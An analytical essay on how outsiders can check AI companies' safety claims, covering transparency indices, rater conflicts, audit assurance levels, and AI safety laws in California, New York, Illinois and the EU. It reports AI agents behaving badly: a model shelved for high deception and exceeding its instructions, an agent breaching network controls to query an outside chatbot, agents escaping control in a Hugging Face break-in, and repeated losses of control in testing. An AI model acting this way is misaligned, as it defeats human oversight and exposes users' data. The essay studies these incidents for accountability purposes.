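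Helen Toner was then a member of OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her over the paper. He considered it dangerous to OpenAI, particularly while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. Soon after this dispute, the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner left the board when he returned. She later said that after the paper came out, he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

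Altman's objection fits the theory. Outsiders take a director's criticism seriously because she has seen more than they have and has something to lose by speaking. For the same reasons, insiders are the most useful witnesses for anyone rating a company, though the dispute shows that they can suffer for speaking.

The contrast between the two companies has since weakened, as Anthropic went on to release some of the most capable models in the world. Its early restraint may have been sincere, but a costly signal is evidence of what a company intended at the time, and those intentions can change as its competitors and investors change.

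### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI suffered a setback of this kind in 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

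The timing was bad for OpenAI, whose annual developer event was the next day. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Some people suspected a publicity stunt meant to make the technology look powerful, but Jackson thought this unlikely, given how investors were reacting to safety concerns. A newspaper revealed the decision first, which also counts slightly against a stunt, though companies sometimes leak their own news.

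The cost of the decision is harder to estimate. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only weeks before. It was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, and it might have struggled to serve the extra demand for a better model. It also kept the base model for later versions, and by the start of December Gray Swan was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI therefore seems to have lost weeks of sales from an upgrade but kept most of the value of what it had spent building it.

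OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that its alignment tests can stop a release, which no safety framework can prove on paper. But a careless company might have made the same choice. Businesses don't want an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so the decision protected OpenAI's product as well as the public. Shelving a model that customers would love and that endangered only other people would be much stronger evidence of care. Outsiders also don't know what standard the model had to meet or how far short it fell, so they can't tell whether OpenAI would stop the next one.

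OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, made the decision more like a policy. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. In Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's terms, OpenAI was tying its hands, though loosely, because it still decides what counts as enough evidence.

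OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its agents, working on a search task, found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on TechCrunch, says OpenAI described the pause as a real competitive disadvantage. It also reports Anthropic's statement that it delayed the first stage of training a new model by six weeks, though no accident had prompted the delay.

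Anthropic's delay could be better evidence of caution than OpenAI's, because it was longer and because any company with a leaking network, as OpenAI had, must stop to repair it. However, Anthropic's delay is harder to check. Outsiders could see that something had gone wrong at OpenAI, but they can't tell whether caution or late chips caused a six-week gap in Anthropic's private schedule.

### Why silence should give a company away, and doesn't

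Costly signals would hardly matter if markets forced every company to reveal the truth. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that markets can do this, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose five companies have safety levels of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each can prove its level at no cost, and readers know this. If all five stay silent, readers assume the average, 50, so the companies at 90 and 70 gain by disclosing. The average of the other three is 30, so the company at 50 discloses. That leaves an average of 20, so the company at 30 discloses as well. Readers then know that the only silent company is the one at 10, even though no law requires disclosure.

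The argument works only if companies can prove what they disclose. AI companies can prove that they have published a whistleblowing policy, but they can't easily prove that employees use it without fear. Disclosing numbers may not solve this problem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards that would tighten as models became more capable. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. The figures OpenAI gave came from its internal code, so outsiders couldn't verify them.

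Disclosure must also do companies little or no harm. Suppose that, through legal risk and help to competitors, disclosing is as bad for each of the five companies as losing 25 points. The companies at 90 and 70 still disclose. The one at 50 doesn't, because disclosing would gain it only 20 points over the silent average of 30. Unravelling stops with three of the five companies silent, and the one at 50 is much better than readers assume.

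Finally, readers have to notice when a company is silent and penalize it. If they assume that a silent company is average, the companies at 50, 30 and 10 have no reason to disclose, even if they lose nothing by disclosing. If disclosing also takes 25 points from a company, the one at 70 stays silent too and only the one at 90 discloses.

The results of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index look more like this last case than like full unravelling. IBM scored 95 and disclosed information on six indicators that no other company satisfied. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports, although a company with little overlap would seem to benefit from saying so.

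The largest developers ranked close together. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models. They scored between 31 and 46 and took five of the six places from fourth to ninth, out of 13 companies. If the ranking were random, these five would fall within six consecutive places only about 3% of the time.

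Wan and colleagues suspect that companies want to avoid a bad score but don't aim for a very good one. That motive makes sense, because a bottom ranking produces an embarrassing headline. Moving from 40 to 80 means answering dozens of awkward questions about data and computing power, and most readers won't notice the improvement. But scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into its paperwork, and five companies with similar products and lawyers might settle on similar answers without thinking about their rank. The bunching of scores is therefore consistent with the suspected motive but doesn't prove it.

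Changes in the scores offer some further support. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places for transparency in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. OpenAI was the world's most valuable private company that year, so its investors evidently didn't treat its low transparency as a reason to leave. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where it is weakest.

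### The price of candour

A company that searches for its own failures and publishes them can appear worse than one that doesn't search. OpenAI's disclosure policy, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, allows any employee to propose an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI investigates every failed safeguard, even if nobody was harmed.

The September incident shows how such a policy can give critics material. OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. Users' images leaked as a result. A rival without that kind of monitoring might never have discovered the behaviour, and so would have had no delay to explain.

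OpenAI's record of disclosure is uneven. According to Jackson, its agents gained access to Australian government medical data, and the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. He cites both the incidents and the delay as reasons not to trust OpenAI with decisions about releases. The criticism of the delay is fair, and it gives companies a reason to report promptly. But counting incidents against them discourages reporting, because a company that discloses its incidents will look worse than one that hides a larger number.

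Raters can reduce this problem by grading a company's response to an incident separately from the incident itself. The Future of Life Institute took a step towards this in 2026 by adding an indicator on major incidents, which covers how companies handle harms that their systems cause or allegedly cause. But a reviewer still gives a single grade for the whole domain, so a company can't be sure that an honest report will help its grade more than hurt it.

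Altman and Brockman argued that common standards would stop more careful companies from falling behind. This is plausible, though it also suited their company, which had just paused. If a rule binds every company, a careful one no longer stands out by obeying it. That matters to a company that wants a reputation for safety, but hardly at all to the public, which benefits from caution whatever the reason for it.

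### What the raters want

Raters have interests too. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index, also campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing so. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey.

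Both indicators belong to the information sharing domain, which has ten indicators. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, a company with full marks on these two would score 0.8 points more in the domain, and 0.13 more overall, than an otherwise identical company with zero on both. The overall difference is about a third of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and more than enough to lift OpenAI from a C to a C+ or to put Alibaba ahead of Z.ai.

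The institute has a reasonable defence. It publishes its indicators, and an outside panel awards the grades and decides how much weight each indicator gets. A company's view on whether anyone should build superintelligence is relevant to how it will behave if it gets close to building it. The survey asks about subjects on which little is public, such as whistleblowing and internal use of models, so a company's refusal to answer leaves the public knowing less.

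The case for the survey indicator is stronger than the case for the statement. A company that sincerely believed a ban would hand the technology to less careful developers would lose credit for disagreeing with the institute that grades it. The panel doesn't fully remove this concern, because one member, Stuart Russell, signed the statement and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for regulation. People who have spent years studying extreme risks are naturally more worried about them than most, so a panel of experts without such views would be hard to find. Their views probably lower every company's grade more than they change the order. A reader who doubts the institute's neutrality should therefore trust the ranking more than the grades, the highest of which is a C+. The institute could show how much the two indicators affect the results by publishing the scores with and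 without them.

Unlike the institute, which has a cause to promote, Artificial Analysis has commercial partners. It launched its Safety Index alongside a list of risks developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from more than twenty other organisations. Several of these build models, including AI21 Labs, Nous Research and the South Korean company Naver. Others, such as CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, sell security. The partners helped decide which harms to prioritise, and their interests may have affected their choices. Model builders might prefer to leave out flattery and manipulation because any product could do badly on them, and security companies benefit when buyers worry about cyberattacks.

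In its defence, Artificial Analysis says it wanted to set a baseline for the industry before taking on contested subjects. That is a sensible way to start, because a score for political bias would start a political argument. Artificial Analysis names its partners, and most of its tests are public. It tests open models without filters, which can put partners such as AI21 Labs and Nvidia at a disadvantage because they publish their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta aren't on the list of partners.

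The partners' influence is therefore more likely to affect which harms the index covers than how a particular model scores. If the planned additions, which include deception and flattery, are repeatedly postponed, the suspicion that partners influence coverage will look better founded. Gray Swan, also a partner, publishes its own safety results, so readers shouldn't count the two sets of results as wholly independent.

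University researchers who rate AI companies have their own careers to consider, because these companies want to hire people who understand them well enough to grade them. Kevin Klyman, one of the leaders of the 2025 transparency index, started work at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page, and state that they had finalised all the scores before then and that another member of the team reviewed his contributions. Google's score fell by six points that year, which doesn't suggest favouritism. But disclosing a job afterwards can't rule out that a researcher was already wary of offending a future employer while working on the ratings.

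### Does being scored improve anything?

Ratings can change what companies write down. The transparency index led some companies to set up internal procedures for deciding what to disclose, though many of the gains in their scores didn't last. The index may have had a more durable effect through the law, since a company can't ignore a legal duty as easily as a researcher's questions. According to Wan and colleagues, the first edition informed the European Union's transparency requirements for general-purpose AI and a bill in the US Congress.

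Whether a score changes what a company does depends largely on the easiest way to earn it. A company can meet an indicator for having a written policy just by writing one, but to meet an indicator for paying outsiders to find flaws, it has to set up a scheme and pay them. Raters who want companies to behave better should prefer the second kind of indicator, even though documents are easier to score.

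Harsh grades can also lead companies to stop cooperating with a rater, which may be why xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey. A rater that depends on voluntary answers might therefore be tempted to go easy on the companies that still reply.

One change at OpenAI shows how hard it is to tell whether a rating changed a company's behavior. In July 2026, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a new model internally before its staff used it widely, instead of afterwards. By November, OpenAI was requiring tests of a model's alignment, and of how easily OpenAI could monitor it, before staff could use it outside an isolated research environment. This was close to what the institute had recommended, but OpenAI attributed its tighter requirements to the break-in at Hugging Face, which became a security emergency in the same month that the institute published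 its grades.

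## How a company's claims can be checked

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims without its help. To check others, they need access to its unreleased models or its files, which the company usually has to agree to. For example, OpenAI says it now tests a new model's alignment before most of its staff can use the model, but only someone who has seen OpenAI's records can find out whether it follows this rule.

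### Checks that need no permission

Reading a company's documents requires the least cooperation from the company. It can confirm that a company made a promise, and occasionally that it didn't keep one. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, compared OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework with the company's later system cards. In the framework, published in May, OpenAI had said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three tiers for each. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

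The Midas Project relied on public system cards, so anyone can check its finding. But the cards show only that OpenAI didn't publish any tiers. Its staff may have assigned them privately. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it was complying with the law and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, under which it had rated Astra. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, so it can't fully make up for the missing tiers.

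Outsiders can also repeat a company's tests on the released model, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan do with tests of their own. This can confirm claims about how a product behaves. Take OpenAI's claim that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. If a tester makes n independent attempts of the same kind and the true refusal rate is p, then 95% of the time the result will fall within this distance of p:

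margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 200 attempts, the margin of error is about 3.9 percentage points. A tester who got 89% would have no reason to doubt OpenAI's figure, but one who got 80% would. The comparison is usually harder in practice, because companies seldom publish every question they used, and a tester who is better at getting past refusals will get a lower refusal rate even if the company reported its result honestly. The company may also have changed its filters since it ran the test.

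Ordinary customers get the model with its safeguards on, so they can't confirm what it could do without them. They also can't test the models that a company's staff are using before release.

### Testing and review by invitation

Testers who get a model before release can check claims about dangerous abilities while the company still has time to act on the results. The company can also give them a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that companies can strongly influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what gets published.

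METR disclosed some of the terms of its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. It had access to the model for some weeks before release, could read the model's reasoning and took no payment. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about GPT-5's training, but METR had little means of verifying the answers. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. This doesn't mean OpenAI removed anything, but when a company can block a report, the criticisms that appear in it are better evidence than the absence of others.

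A reviewer who reads a company's internal evidence can check whether the company's conclusions follow from it. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe, together with a review by METR. METR accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low, but had reservations about some of Anthropic's arguments and about how the company had handled some of the evidence.

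A mixed verdict like this is more useful than an endorsement, because readers learn that the reviewer found the conclusion more convincing than the argument for it. But because the company assembles the file, a reviewer who can spot a bad argument in it may still not notice that an experiment is missing.

Directly testing a company's internal systems reduces this problem. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents.

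### Four levels of assurance

A full audit would combine all these checks. In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a company's claims about safety and security. The auditor would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Unlike model testing, an audit examines the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A test of a released chatbot can't detect a danger from a model that only staff use, or a manager who approves launches without reading the safety results. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

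Their proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Assurance here means that someone other than the party making a claim provides grounds for trusting it, and each level gives stronger grounds than the one below. The middle column of the table below summarises the proposal, and the last column applies it to Google DeepMind's claim that it has fully implemented its safety framework.

| Level | What the auditor does | What this could establish about the claim |
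|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at a particular system | One Gemini model went through the tests in the framework, and its safeguards work |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes a wider view of the company | Records and staff interviews show that the company followed the framework for its main models |
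| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems, procedures and risks | No important model, team or internal use escapes the framework |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Nobody has forged the records or hidden a model from the auditor |

An AAL-1 audit could disprove Google DeepMind's claim if the company had skipped a test on the one model, but it couldn't confirm the word "fully". An AAL-2 audit could come much closer. It would probably find ordinary failures, such as a late test or an unfinished safeguard, which are more likely than an elaborate fraud. The auditor would first have to settle what "fully" meant, because Google DeepMind had limited its answer to risks it had already detected. Even an AAL-4 audit of this claim wouldn't show that the framework was good.

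Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all developers of frontier AI, meaning models no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no buyer or legislator can currently get an assurance that rules out a company deceiving its auditor.

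Audits also go out of date. A finding about Gemini may stop being true within days if Google DeepMind changes the model or its filters, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions it depends on and to expire when any of them no longer holds. Under this rule, a "verified" badge with no date or model version would be almost worthless.

Companies object to giving auditors deep access partly because it could expose trade secrets and help attackers. These concerns are reasonable, but other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors see confidential accounts, and companies pay security testers to break into their networks. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team read sensitive files on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

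A shortage of auditors is harder to overcome. METR passed up the chance to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked staff time, and auditing a whole company takes much more work. If demand grows faster than the supply of competent auditors, companies may buy audits that are only a formality, a danger that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

They also worry that an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it, and that the company can shop around for a lenient one. They suggest, among other remedies, standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some of the proposal's authors work at organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, which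 could gain work if audits became standard. That is a reason to look closely at their case for more auditing, although they are also asking for stricter rules on people like themselves.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

California was the first American state to turn AI companies' safety frameworks into legal obligations, through a law called SB 53 that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if one incident of certain kinds, such as an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in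 damage.

When one of these companies releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months, but these summaries aren't public.

SB 53 forbids developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have implemented their frameworks or comply with them. These rules extend beyond official filings, so they could apply to a survey answer such as "fully implemented" if the company knew that an important safeguard was missing. They don't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. They also don't cover most marketing, so a company that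 exaggerates how rarely its chatbot flatters users would be liable only under some other law, if at all.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. They also removed the requirement to publish risk assessments for models used internally.

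New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, with some important differences.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
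| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

All three require a company to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also share California's rule on misleading statements, including its good-faith exception.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law. California only requires a company to describe how it approaches each subject in its framework, but the amended text from the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. A vague framework could therefore be a violation in New York.

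New York is still setting up its oversight of AI developers. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the state's oversight office made that hire in September 2026. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the office began registering large developers on 10 November and that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law a week later.

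Illinois went further than either state by requiring audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework. The auditor gets whatever materials are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may forbid copying or make the auditor read the files on company premises. It pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the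 company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This looks more like AAL-2 than AAL-1 on access, but it is weaker on independence because the company chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The state receives a redacted report, so officials may have to rely on the auditor for the parts they can't read. The auditor also checks compliance with a framework the company wrote. More precise promises give the company more ways to fail the audit, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones.

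### Reports to the European regulator

The European Union relies more on private reports to a regulator. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet those duties. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

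That chapter applies to the most capable models. A signatory must give its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must send the office a report on each model, normally before release, with the model's test results, its safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

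Companies must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure has the shortest deadline.

The AI Office can see far more than a reader of system cards, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only when those help others assess or reduce the risk. Stanford's transparency index gives companies no credit for reports that aren't public.

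The possible fines are also much larger than in the American states. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

### The first complaints

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times, citing missing risk tiers. OpenAI says in its framework that it will assign tiers, and the law requires the company to follow its framework and publish summaries of the assessments. Either OpenAI never assigned any tiers and so didn't follow its framework, or it assigned them and seems to have left the results out of its reports. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its Preparedness ratings serve the same purpose, which is more convincing for cyberattacks than for loss of control.

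The Midas Project can't take the company to court over this, because SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Even if he sued and won on all three counts, the penalty would be at most $3 million.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The title page of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

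SB 53's definitions would have fit the break-in poorly. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but not if it does so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law didn't cover the incident and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

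In part of his case, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it was breaking its own internal policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped. He says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and was working constructively with Bonta's office.

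The court has not yet tested these allegations. But Bonta says OpenAI told his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. None of the ratings included this figure. We don't know how serious most of those cases were, or how many a rival would have to report if an attorney general asked.

Unlike the other checks, a subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, so a company can't simply decline it, though it can still resist. Bonta says OpenAI responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, even a state government has had trouble getting the records that an AAL-2 auditor would need, although a judge can order a company to produce them.

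### What staff can tell outsiders

Employees can reveal things that a company has left out of its files or that an outsider wouldn't know to ask for. SB 53 bars developers from punishing some employees who do this. It protects those who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information, but doesn't have to be right.

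If the employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the reporting employee monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

The protection doesn't explicitly cover disclosures to journalists or the public. An engineer who works on products and sees something alarming may not be covered either, though California's general whistleblower law still applies. Legislators dropped contractors from the bill, and outside testers often work under contract, so some of the people best placed to notice a misleading system card don't have this protection.

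David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including its system cards, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism is hard to dismiss because his job let him see how test results became published claims. But "broken" is a judgment of a whole company, and someone else who saw the same events might have called the culture strained or merely rushed. The word also doesn't establish whether any particular statement in a system card was false. For that, he would have to say something more specific, such as that managers had deleted a bad result from a draft. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter either. Both statements could be true, since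 a company can tighten its controls because its culture is poor.

Jan Leike's claim in 2024 that his team at OpenAI was short of computing power is easier to check. Several other people described the same shortage, and OpenAI's allocation records could confirm or refute it. Forecasts are the hardest to check. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Their warning deserves attention because they may know about unreleased models that make this more likely, but OpenAI's records could not confirm it.

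The number of people who resign from a company is much less informative than what its current and former employees say. Large companies lose more staff than small ones, and reporters write more about departures from famous companies. Former employees may have a grievance, and current employees may own shares and have good reason to keep quiet.

Testimony is therefore most valuable when it shows an investigator where to look. An employee who remembers which test a company dropped, and when, gives an auditor or attorney general something specific to request. The public may never hear what the employee reported. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports, but the law requires him to combine the reports and remove the names.
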